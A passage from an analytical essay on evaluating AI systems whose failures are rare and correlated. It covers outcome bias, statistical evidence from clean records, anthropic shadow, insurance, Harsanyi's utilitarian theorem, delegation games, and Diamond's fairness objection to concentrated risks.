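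Another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, which left no room for hidden information. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from minus 30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and minus 6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he turned it down. Students rated his decision to take the sure $200 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

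In the last experiment, the bias favoured the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students how willing they were to let a fellow student choose between two decks of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In some conditions the fellow student first drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win, because a loss suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards. But after the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

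Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died. FORRT's replication registry entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this as the only replication of the original study and classes it as successful.

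The study covered only one scenario, however, and only 44 participants said that results should not count. Those 44 still showed outcome bias. Most of the others thought results should count, perhaps because they took "a good decision" to mean one that ended well, or because they reject the distinction that Baron and Hershey draw.

### What ten clean years are worth

Results can still be evidence about risk. Baron and Hershey point out that you can learn about a deck of unknown composition by drawing cards from it, but you learn nothing from drawing a card from an ordinary deck and putting it back. An AI population with unknown weaknesses is like the unknown deck, except that we can draw from it only once a year.

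Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the population has no tail risk and that it has the growing tail of the running example. Ten clean years are certain if there is no tail risk and have a probability of 89.5 percent if there is a growing tail. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those probabilities, which moves them from 50–50 to about 53–47 in favour of no tail, so the observer has learned almost nothing about which hypothesis is true.

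Meanwhile the danger, if it exists, has grown. The next table shows what this observer should expect in the following year if the probability of failure keeps rising at the same pace.

| Clean years so far | Probability of the growing tail | Expected balance next year, per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.85 |
| 6 | 49% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 47% | −0.56 |
| 30 | 28% | −1.59 |
| 51 | 6% | +0.06 |

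Each clean year makes it a little less probable that the tail is growing, but for decades the possible loss grows faster than that probability falls. After six clean years, the observer should expect the next one to do more harm than good. The expected balance becomes positive again only after 51 clean years.

The record is also weak evidence if the yearly probability of failure, the *hazard*, stays constant. A gain of 1 a year balances a loss of 150 if the hazard is 1 in 150. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true hazard is lower, the record must be so long that a population with a hazard of exactly 1 in 150 would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing it. For *n* clean years, this means

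(149/150)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which first holds at *n* = 448. Ten clean years only rule out hazards above about 26 percent at the same level of confidence. A population with a hazard of 1 in 30, five times the break-even rate, would get through ten years without a failure 71 percent of the time.

An engineer with good reasons to expect a low hazard could be confident much sooner, but that confidence would come mostly from those reasons, not from the record.

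### Why a thousand agents don't help

If losses strike people independently, it is correct to multiply the years by the number of people. A thousand people using AI for ten years then make 10,000 person-years, far more than 448. With a constant hazard of 1 in 150 a year for each person, a group of 1,000 should have six or seven losses a year, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 800. One clean year would be strong evidence that the hazard was lower.

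If failure is shared, all 1,000 people have the same result each year, so their ten years provide only ten observations. Adding another million users would not provide more evidence. Counting days instead of years would not help either, because the chance of failure each day is correspondingly smaller.

Real AI populations probably lie between the two versions, but even a modest correlation makes most of the data redundant. Statisticians often estimate that *n* correlated observations are as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. By this formula, 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 10 independent agents.

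A large population does provide excellent data on the agents' individual faults, but very little on a shock that hits them all.

A growing hazard also makes the record harder to use, because the population was safer in the early years than it is now. In the running example, the failure probabilities over the first ten years average 1.1 percent. Even someone who knew that average exactly and used it to forecast year 11 would predict only half the actual probability, which is 2.2 percent. The damage from a failure may also have changed if people have lost their fallbacks, and the company may have replaced the underlying model several times. Discarding the old data avoids this error but leaves even fewer observations.

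### Records that only survivors can read

Some failures would also kill the people who keep the record. No one can look back on a catastrophe that left no one alive, so the past will look safer than it was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how this could bias estimates of extinction risks such as asteroid impacts, and called the effect the *anthropic shadow*.

The effect appears in a simple model. An event had probability *P* of happening in the past, and if it happened, observers survived with probability *Q*. Among the possible histories that still contain observers, the event happened in a share of

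*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, that share is about 9 percent. Observers who estimated *P* from how often such events occur in histories like theirs would get far too low a figure, and the error is larger for deadlier events.

Critics answer that survival is itself evidence. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a large firing squad and every shot misses. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though only a surviving prisoner could wonder about it. Likewise, a clean history is evidence for a low *P* because a high *P* would probably have left nobody to look back. On this view, the probability of finding a clean history is 1 − *P*, as it is for events that everyone survives. Defenders of the shadow consider only the histories with observers, which makes the probability (1 − *P*)/(1 −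 *P* + *PQ*). As *Q* approaches zero, this approaches 1 for any *P* below 1, so a clean history provides no evidence about *P*.

The critics have the stronger position on AI populations. The people who depend on an AI population were alive before it started, and they could have worked out then how likely they were to survive under each hypothesis. They would have had no reason to plan on later ignoring their survival as evidence.

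The dispute hardly matters for a ten-year record. If a failure in the running example killed everyone, the critics would move the even odds to 53–47, and defenders of the shadow would leave them at 50–50. The dispute would matter for a record of several centuries, but nobody will have one soon.

In the running example, a failure leaves everyone alive at a welfare of 51, so there is no anthropic shadow, but ordinary survivorship bias is still possible. If operators ran 1,000 AI populations with the growing tail and shut each one down at its first failure, about 895 would still be running after ten years, all with perfect records. A reviewer who studied only those would find perfect records whatever the hazard had been. Counting the populations that had been shut down would correct this bias.

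### Near misses, stress tests and insurance

A near miss is an event that could have become a failure but didn't, such as the simultaneous outage of September 2026, which ended within hours. Near misses are useful evidence because they happen more often than failures. If one potential failure in twenty becomes an actual one, an annual failure hazard of 1 in 150 implies a near miss in about 13 percent of years. Then 21 years without a near miss would support the same conclusion as 448 years without a failure. This inference is only as reliable as the one-in-twenty figure, which has to come from an understanding of how failures develop. Outcome bias is also a danger, because people can easily take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work.

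A stress test creates the dangerous conditions on purpose. An operator could switch off the shared model for a day to see what people can still do without it, or give every agent the same faulty instruction and count how many follow it. Vaid's experiments with a planted cheat did something similar on a small scale.

We learn more from such tests about how bad a failure would be than about how likely it is, but that still helps. If a drill showed that each person would lose 75 in a failure instead of 150, the break-even hazard would double to 1 in 75, and 224 clean years would be enough, rather than 448. But a test covers only the conditions somebody thought of, and people who know a drill will end tomorrow may cope better than they would in a real failure.

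Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there is no useful claims history for large correlated AI failures. One response has been to withdraw cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by using optional standard wording from Verisk, which drafts their policy forms.

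Other insurers rely on tests instead of past claims. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than an initial assessment indicated. Such policies suit a fault in one company's chatbot better than a fault in a model that thousands of policyholders use, which could lead all of them to claim at once.

An insurer may refuse coverage even when failure is improbable. In year 3 of the running example, a premium of 0.9 per person would exactly cover the expected loss and bring in 900 a year. If losses were independent, even an unusually bad year with 14 victims would cost only 2,100. If each person faced the same probability of loss but everyone lost at once, a single failure would cost 150,000, or about 167 years of premiums.

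## Judging by expected welfare

Someone who judges by expected welfare treats a shared failure and scattered losses alike. The fair insurance premium is 0.9 per person in both cases, although an insurer needs a much larger reserve for the shared failure. In year 3 each person's expected welfare is 200.1 with the AI population and 200 without it, so both cases pass. The margin is small because the 0.6 percent probability of failure is close to the break-even point of 1 in 150 (0.67 percent).

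This standard is stricter than judging by the record. It would end the AI population after year 3, when almost 99 percent of such populations still have no failures. But it may seem odd to count 1,000 simultaneous losses no more heavily than 1,000 losses spread across many separate failures. The most influential argument for this view is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

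Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from rankings of prospects. Each person has a ranking, which we can read as the order of how good the prospects are for that person. A social evaluator, who could be anyone judging on behalf of the group, has a ranking of how good they are overall. Harsanyi assumed that all these rankings obey expected utility theory, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reduce to four axioms:

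- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** for any prospects *A*, *B* and *C*, if *A* is at least as good as *B* and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is also at least as good as *C*.
- **Independence:** if *A* is better than *B*, it stays better when we mix the same chance of *C* into both.
- **Continuity:** if *B* ranks below *A* but above *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is better than *B*, and some other mixture of them is worse than *B*.

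Continuity rules out treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad, so a small gain can outweigh a low enough probability of one.

If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, they rank prospects as if they gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and preferred the prospect with the higher expected utility. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Harsanyi also needed the ex ante Pareto principle, in a slightly stronger form than before. In this form, one prospect is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Two prospects are therefore equally good overall if they are equally good for each person.

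From these premises, as Mongin and Pivato state the theorem, there are positive weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that, for every prospect *p*,

*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*

Here *W* is the evaluator's expected utility and *U*₁ to *U*ₙ are the expected utilities of the *n* people. The weights need not be equal. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Everyone's utility then depends on welfare in the same way, and the evaluator adds the utilities up.

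### The coin toss in the proof

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an elementary proof for two people, Ann and Bob. Each person's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and their best has a utility of 1. An outcome has a utility of 0.7 for Ann if it is exactly as good for her as a 70 percent chance of her best outcome and a 30 percent chance of her worst. The evaluator's scale runs from 0, when both have their worst outcome, to 1, when both have their best.

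Take an outcome in which Ann's utility is *a* and Bob's is *s*, and call its utility for the evaluator *x*. To find *x*, compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Together** | Ann *a*, Bob *s* | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| **Apart** | Ann *a*, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob *s* |

In both rows, Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0, and Bob has an even chance of *s* or 0. By the Pareto principle, the two tosses are equally good. "Together" is worth *x*/2, because tails is worth nothing.

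If the coin lands heads in "Apart", Bob has his worst outcome. As long as Bob's outcome is fixed at his worst, the evaluator has to rank outcomes as Ann does, so heads is worth *w* × *a*, where *w* is the value of giving Ann her best outcome and Bob his worst. Similarly, tails is worth *v* × *s*, where *v* is the value of giving Bob his best outcome and Ann her worst. So *x*/2 = (*wa* + *vs*)/2, which makes *x* the weighted sum *wa* + *vs*.

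The step in the proof that matters most for AI populations is the claim that the two tosses are equally good. In "Together", Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly, as in a shared failure, while in "Apart" exactly one of them does badly. Anyone who thinks a shared failure is worse than scattered losses has to reject this step.

Once social value is a weighted sum, the ex ante and ex post approaches agree. If *q*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, then

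Σᵢ *a*ᵢ Σₛ *q*(*s*) *u*ᵢ(*s*) = Σₛ *q*(*s*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*s*)

The left side is the ex ante calculation and the right side is the ex post one. They are equal because *q*(*s*) is the same for everyone, so it can be moved outside the sum over people. This is generally impossible if people hold different beliefs.

If utility equals welfare, the left side in year 3 is 1,000 × 200.1 = 200,100. For a shared failure, the right side is also 0.994 × 201,000 + 0.006 × 51,000 = 200,100. For scattered losses, the total in each state is 201,000 minus 150 per victim. The expected number of victims is 6, so the average total is again 200,100.

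### The case for following everyone's prospects

Harsanyi regarded the Pareto principle as a form of individualism that leaves no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values" (quoted in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk). A regulator who stopped the AI population in year 3 would make the prospects of all 1,000 people worse. If the regulator is acting for those people, it is hard to see what could justify this.

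Repetition provides another argument for the principle. Suppose Janet and John can each take a sure 400 or an even chance of 900, and they face this choice 1,000 times, with a separate coin toss each time. If their welfare adds up, there is a more than 99.9 percent chance that both end up with more by always gambling. An evaluator who rejected each gamble because it creates inequality would almost certainly leave both of them worse off. Even the sum of square roots favours the gambles if we apply it to the final totals.

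This second argument works for many small, independent risks but is weak for a shared failure that would wipe out 150 years of gains, because nobody lives long enough for such losses to average out.

Critics of the principle reply that people accept such gambles only because they don't know who will lose. This objection is weaker if failure would affect everyone equally, because then no outcome leaves some worse off than others.

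### Consistent choices over time

The premise that the evaluator should obey expected utility theory needs its own defence. The economist Peter Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, offers one based on decisions made in stages. He represents them as trees, with some points where a person chooses and others where chance decides, and imposes three conditions on a theory of choice:

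- It has to cover every finite tree.
- Its advice at a later point in a tree has to be the same as if the tree had started there.
- Only the consequences that are available may affect its advice, not the shape of the tree.

Hammond shows that a theory that meets these conditions must rank prospects completely and transitively and must satisfy independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility theory.

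An evaluator who violates independence can make a plan and then abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose an evaluator prefers a sure gain of 3 for everyone to an 80 percent chance of 4, but prefers a 20 percent chance of 4 to a 25 percent chance of 3. A pilot project has a 75 percent chance of being cancelled, in which case nobody gains anything. If it goes ahead, the evaluator will choose between the sure 3 and the 80 percent chance of 4. At the start, this amounts to a choice between a 25 percent chance of 3 and a 20 percent chance of 4, so the evaluator plans to take the 80 percent chance of 4. Once the project goes ahead, however, the evaluator prefers the sure 3 and abandons the plan.

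Mark Machina and Edward McClennen deny that a later point in a decision tree is the same as a fresh start, because someone who has resolved to gamble can keep to the resolution. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), Hammond replies that we would then have to ask what came before every decision, including any past resolutions. His 1992 paper allows for this by counting a broken resolution as a consequence if it matters ethically. But he concedes that his principle becomes a tautology if consequences can include anything of ethical relevance. An evaluator could then count the broken plan, or the fairness of a lottery that has already taken place, as part of the outcome and stay consistent, so how much the argument rules out depends on what we include in an outcome.

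The argument from consistency doesn't establish utilitarianism, even if it succeeds. Someone who adds the square roots of people's welfare in each state and then averages over states also obeys expected utility theory. Hammond told Mongin that by 1983 he had come to think that consistency over time requires an ex post approach.

Hammond gets from there to a sum of individual welfare by assuming that only each person's own chances matter, regardless of how they are correlated with other people's. He reasons that the description of a person's outcome already includes everything that matters to that person. For example, if a shared failure is worse because no one is left to help, that should appear as a larger loss for each victim. The running example sets the loss at 150 in both versions, so by this reasoning they don't differ in any way that matters. People who object to treating "Together"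 and "Apart" as equally good will reject this assumption for the same reason.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not support utilitarianism, even if its premises are true. John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi added up utilities, which he derived from rankings of risky prospects. A person's utility rises with their welfare, but not necessarily in proportion to it.

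Suppose it rises with the square root of welfare. A sure 25 is then better for a person than an even chance of 0 or 64, because 5 is more than the average of 0 and 8. The theorem still holds, but the evaluator now adds up square roots and gives more weight to gains for the worse off, a view called *prioritarianism*. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. The choice of utility function changes the result for year 3:

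| Utility | With the AI population | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to welfare | 200.1 | 200 |
| Square root of welfare | 14.135 | 14.142 |

With square-root utility, the AI population passes in years 1 and 2 but fails in year 3. It fails in both versions because each person's expected utility is the same whether losses are shared or scattered. Risk aversion makes the standard stricter without making it sensitive to whether people lose together.

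The argument for utilitarianism therefore needs *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, which says that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. The running example also relies on this assumption. It implies that a sure amount of welfare is no better than an even chance of double or nothing, which the philosopher John Broome found implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence, which is that impartiality requires the same attitude to risk for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. That seems a weak reason to impose risk neutrality on people who would rather be cautious.

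Greaves defends Harsanyi differently in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "well-being" was vague before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as much better" had no fixed meaning. Similarly, people can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width or twice the volume. On this view, Harsanyi was free to define the scale by people's rankings of risky prospects, and Sen's question of whether utility is really welfare has no definite answer. Mongin and Pivato are more cautious. They think Sen's argument shows only that utility might not measure welfare, and that additional axioms could establish that it does.

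If Greaves is right, the numbers in the running example have to come from choices about risk. We could ask people what chance of failure they would accept for a gain of 1. If the most they would accept is 1 in 150, the loss is 150 by definition, and that figure already includes their caution. Year 3 passes because its 0.6 percent chance of failure is less than 1 in 150.

Health economists also use a *time trade-off*, in which they ask people how many years in a poor state would be as good as one year in a good state. If the figure of 150 came from such questions, people could accept every number in the example and still reasonably refuse the AI population in year 3. A regulator who uses expected welfare should therefore check how the analysts measured the loss before making any extra allowance for risk. Otherwise, the regulator may count people's caution twice.

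### Delegation games

AI researchers also use expected welfare to judge groups of agents. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Wood (2024) study people, called *principals*, who each delegate all their choices to their own AI agent. Each combination of the agents' choices gives every agent and every principal a payoff. The *principals' welfare* is their average payoff, or the expected value of that average if the agents choose at random. *Welfare regret* is how far the principals' welfare falls short of the highest the agents could have achieved.

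In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but congestion costs each car 3 if both take the autobahn and 2 if both take the beachfront. The payoffs, with the first car's listed first, are:

| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

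Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. If they took different routes, the average would be 4. Assuming that each passenger's payoffs are the same as their car's, the welfare regret is 1. It could be larger if, for instance, one passenger preferred the scenic route. The *ideal* welfare, with both passengers getting their favourite outcome at once, would be 6, but no combination of routes achieves that.

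*Collective alignment* measures how similar the agents' preferences are, and a score of 1 means that they are all the same. Sourbut and colleagues shift and rescale each agent's payoffs to make them comparable. They then measure how far each agent is from an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total, average these distances with more weight for agents with stronger preferences, and subtract the result from 1. With the formulas from their experiments, the two cars score about 0.35.

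Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and always makes its best reply to the others, welfare regret can come arbitrarily close to the full gap between the ideal and the worst conceivable welfare. Their main theorem bounds regret in terms of how closely agents' preferences match their principals', how competent each agent is, and how well the agents cooperate. In simulations with randomly generated games, average welfare rose with each of these measures. In small games, alignment affected welfare more than competence did.

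None of these measures captures tail risk. We could describe year 3 as a delegation game by making each payoff a person's expected welfare. Principals' welfare would then be 200.1 for the shared version, the scattered version and a population that gave everyone 200.1 with certainty. Welfare regret would also be the same for all three if the best achievable alternative were the same. Collective alignment doesn't capture tail risk either. If every combination of choices makes all the agents equally well or badly off, they have the same preferences and score 1, however terrible the worst combination is.

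Sourbut and colleagues note that their concepts do not depend heavily on using the plain average as the welfare function. Their definition applies the welfare function to each outcome before averaging over outcomes, so replacing that plain average with a sum of square roots would give the ex post approach. The failure would then have to be a separate outcome instead of being averaged into a payoff. Their regret bounds would also need new proofs, because the existing proofs rely on the plain average.

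### Scores that count the tail

More recent research on AI agents does measure tails, as Nagaraj and Lee do with expected shortfall. We could combine a measure of that kind with expected welfare by giving some weight to the group's average welfare in the worst 1 percent of cases and the remaining weight to expected welfare:

| Version of year 3 | Expected welfare | Average welfare in the worst 1 percent of cases | Weight on the worst cases above which year 3 fails |
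|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered losses | 200.1 | about 199 | about 9% |
| Shared failure | 200.1 | 111 | about 0.1% |

With a weight of 1 percent, for example, scattered losses would pass easily and a shared failure would fail.

This score can violate independence, because mixing a third prospect into each of two others can change which cases count as the worst. An evaluator who used it could therefore end up abandoning plans, as with the pilot project. To avoid this, an evaluator could instead take the group's total welfare in each state, apply a function that gives extra weight to very low totals, and average the results. This method is consistent with expected utility theory.

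But any rule that gives the two versions of year 3 different scores violates the Pareto principle that Harsanyi used, because each person has the same prospects in both. With a weight of 1 percent on the worst cases, the evaluator would also prefer no AI population to the shared version, even though every person's expected welfare is higher in the shared version.

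## Diamond's objection and fair chances

Harsanyi's theorem requires the ex ante Pareto principle and an evaluator who obeys expected utility theory. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the second requirement with an example. A prize worth 4 units of welfare must go to either Ann or Bob, who have equal claims to it and can't share it. The decision maker can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

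| | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give it to Ann:** Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Give it to Ann:** Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Toss:** Ann | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Toss:** Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The total is 4 whatever happens, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond, whom Mongin and Pivato quote, thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

Independence doesn't allow this. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the prize, then switching the winner from Ann to Bob in half of the cases makes no difference, and the toss is no better than giving the prize to Ann. Diamond concluded that the evaluator should not have to obey expected utility theory. Someone who agrees with him can keep the Pareto principle and accept that the tosses "Together" and "Apart" in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem are equally good. They reject the next step, where the evaluator values each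 toss at the average of the values of its two outcomes.

They also have to give up dominance, at least in a form that covers ties. As Mongin and Pivato point out, the two options have equally good outcomes if the coin lands heads and equally good outcomes if it lands tails, so dominance implies that the options are equally good.

### Equalizing expected welfare

Diamond's example gave rise to *ex ante egalitarianism*, which combines the ex ante approach with a rule that counts inequality as bad. If that rule is the sum of square roots, giving the prize to Ann scores √4 + √0 = 2, and the toss scores √2 + √2, or about 2.83.

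Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, turned the view into a theorem of its own. They keep the Pareto principle, continuity and expected utility theory for individuals, but replace the evaluator's independence axiom with two other conditions:

- **Mixture symmetry:** if two prospects are equally good, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other pair of probabilities.
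- **Randomization preference:** if two prospects are equally good overall, but the first is better for one person and the second for another, then an even chance of each is better than either.

Social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, which means that it can contain their squares and products. One version that treats everyone alike ranks prospects by

(mean)² − *K* × (variance)

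where the mean and variance are those of expected utility across people, and *K* measures how much inequality matters. If *K* is 1, giving the prize to Ann scores 4 − 4 = 0 and the toss scores 4 − 0 = 4.

The intuition behind this is old. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it guards against partiality. Eyal argues in *Against Fair Chances* that equal chances aren't valuable in themselves, but even someone who agrees with him could want lots for the second reason.

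Even for people who value fair chances, a lottery has a drawback if its participants dislike risk. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, discuss two patients who need the same kidney. If each values a half chance of getting it at only a quarter of a kidney, the two chances together are worth half a kidney, and a planner who adds up the benefits should give it to one of them outright. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, given the Pareto principle and patients with the same attitude to risk, the lottery is better exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk. In the running example, expected welfare already measures people's interests, so any aversion to inequality is enough to make the lottery better.

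Equal chances are also appropriate only when people's claims are equally strong. In John Broome's theory of fairness, which Sharadin (2016) describes in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, each person's chance of winning an indivisible good should be proportional to the strength of their claim.

### A tail risk that always falls on the same people

In year 3 of the running example, the AI population raises everyone's expected welfare by the same small amount, so both the shared and the scattered versions are acceptable under ex ante egalitarianism. That verdict could change if some people carry more of the risk than others.

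Suppose a failure in year 3 has a probability of 6 percent, and 100 of the 1,000 people would lose 150 each if it happened. The group's expected loss is still 900. In one variant, the victims would always be the same 100 people, perhaps because the systems share a weakness in those people's language. In the other, the victims would be a random 100 of the 1,000.

| | Same 100 people | 100 people by lot |
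|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare of the 100 | 192 | no separate group |
| Expected welfare of everyone else | 201 | 200.1 |
| Average expected welfare | 200.1 | 200.1 |

In both variants, a failure leaves 100 people at 51 and 900 at 201. Utilitarians are therefore indifferent between them, as is anyone who cares only about the final distribution and not about who gets what. An ex ante egalitarian prefers the lot. The Pareto principle favors the lot over having no AI, because the lot improves everyone's prospects. It doesn't favor the fixed risk over having no AI, because the fixed risk worsens the prospects of the 100.

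With the sum of square roots, the unfairness of the fixed risk in year 3 is equivalent to a loss of only about 0.01 units of welfare per person, because 192 and 201 are close. But the unfairness builds up over time. If the same 100 people carried the whole risk for ten years, each of them would expect to lose 155, while everyone else would expect to gain 10. If a new lot were drawn every year, all 1,000 would expect to lose 6.5. Over the decade, concentrating the risk is as bad as taking about 5.5 units from everyone. A regulator who assessed each year separately, starting from 200 each time, would count only about 0.4.

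Adler and Sanchirico ask the same question about a vaccine that protects most people but kills a few, and whether it would help if everyone were equally likely to react badly. To answer it for an AI population, we first have to know whether chance picks the victims or the same people are always at risk. We can't tell from a record without failures, but we could learn a lot by comparing the victims of two failures. If chance picks 100 victims independently each time, about 10 of the first group should also be in the second, whereas a fixed risk would hit all 100 again. A single failure is weaker evidence, because any 100 victims will have something in common, but it is much stronger if investigators had named the vulnerable group beforehand.

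Since large failures are rare, most of the evidence has to come from smaller faults and tests. Operators could check whether outages and errors keep affecting the same clinics, regions or languages, and a stress test could show whose service breaks first. They should also look at who has a fallback, because two patients with the same probability of failure may face very different losses if only one can still see a human doctor. All this evidence is limited because a large failure may not follow the pattern of the small ones.

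The group may also be fixed without anyone knowing who is in it, as when a bad reaction to a vaccine depends on an undiscovered gene. On the available evidence, each of the 1,000 people then has a 0.6 percent chance of being harmed, although 100 of them really face 6 percent. If equal chances on the available evidence were enough for fairness, an audit that identified the 100 would turn a fair risk into an unfair one, so a regulator would have a reason not to run one. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, treat chances as objective probabilities, not degrees of belief. This removes the regulator's reason to stay ignorant, but it also means that equal figures in a table of prospects don't prove that a risk is fair.

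### Fairness as part of the outcome

Broome replies to Diamond that the table leaves out how the prize was awarded. If the toss is better, then "Ann has the prize after a fair toss" must be a better outcome than "Ann has the prize because someone gave it to her". Suppose having had a fair chance is worth 1 unit to whoever loses. The toss then gives a total of 5 in both states, while giving the prize to Ann gives 4. A utilitarian evaluator therefore prefers the toss and violates neither independence nor dominance.

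This may seem to save Harsanyi's theorem by depriving it of content. If evaluators may add anything to the outcomes, no choice can violate independence. Hammond conceded this problem with his own argument from consistency. One way to limit the problem is to add only facts about how each person fares. Fleurbaey notes that having had a chance of winning is a purely personal fact, unlike the degree of inequality in a society. With this restriction, the theorem still excludes any separate concern for how total benefits are distributed.

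However, the theorem no longer determines whether to toss the coin. That now depends on how much a fair chance is worth, which somebody has to decide on other grounds. For the same reason, a regulator can't use the theorem to decide how much to spend on spreading an AI risk more evenly.

Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Diamond's example calls for careful descriptions of outcomes, but they doubt that this alone solves the problem, because the new descriptions could lead to contradictions. For example, Harsanyi's evaluator has to rank all mixtures of the outcomes, including those in which one outcome is certain. But no prospect could make it certain that Ann wins a fair toss that Bob might have won. So after the redescription, the theorem requires the evaluator to rank prospects that can't exist. Broome's reply shows that a supporter of expected utility can prefer the coin, but it makes Harsanyi's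 argument less secure.

### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the coin has landed heads and Ann is about to receive the prize. Giving it to her now looks just like giving it to her without a toss, which was the worse option. It seems the decision maker should toss again, and the same reasoning would apply after every toss, so nobody would ever get the prize.

Mark Machina answers with the example of a mother who has one present and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets the present but prefers to decide by a random draw, and Machina thinks this is rational. After the draw, the losing child has had a chance, so the mother doesn't owe that child another. In Machina's view, a risk that someone has borne is used up but still relevant.

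Epstein and Segal give the same idea a mathematical form. Two people are to share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. The health is worth 10 to either person. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. Society ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 7, and the product is 49.

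Now suppose the first person wins the health. If society multiplies the utilities that are still possible, keeping to the plan gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving both units of money to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30, so society would abandon the plan. Epstein and Segal solve this by still adding the utility each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. The plan then scores 14 × 14 = 196 and the change scores 12 × 15 = 180, so society keeps to the plan.

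This violates Hammond's condition that the advice at a later point should be the same as if the decision had started there. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, accepts that violation for groups. He argues that collective decisions must take account of things already gone, even if a rational individual should look only forward.

Bradley and Stefánsson offer a simpler reason not to toss again. If the decision maker tosses again only because Ann won, Bob's overall chance rises to three-quarters and Ann's falls to one-quarter. Always tossing twice would keep the chances even, but it would be no fairer than tossing once.

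I find these answers convincing for an ordinary coin, but they raise the question of where the history begins. Harsanyi asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than nature's "great biological lottery," which has already taken place. Epstein and Segal discuss this with an example in which one of two people must go to war, and the two are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue.

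A rule of always sending the green-eyed person treats people equally when judged from before birth, since nature assigned the eye colours at random. Epstein and Segal's axioms imply a preference for some form of randomization but leave open whether nature's is enough, because they don't fix a starting time.

The same defence would excuse a tail risk that always falls on one language group, since anyone might have been born into it. It is more reasonable to measure people's chances from the decision to deploy the AI systems, because that decision creates the risk and the people who will bear it already exist by then.

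### An option that is worse in every state

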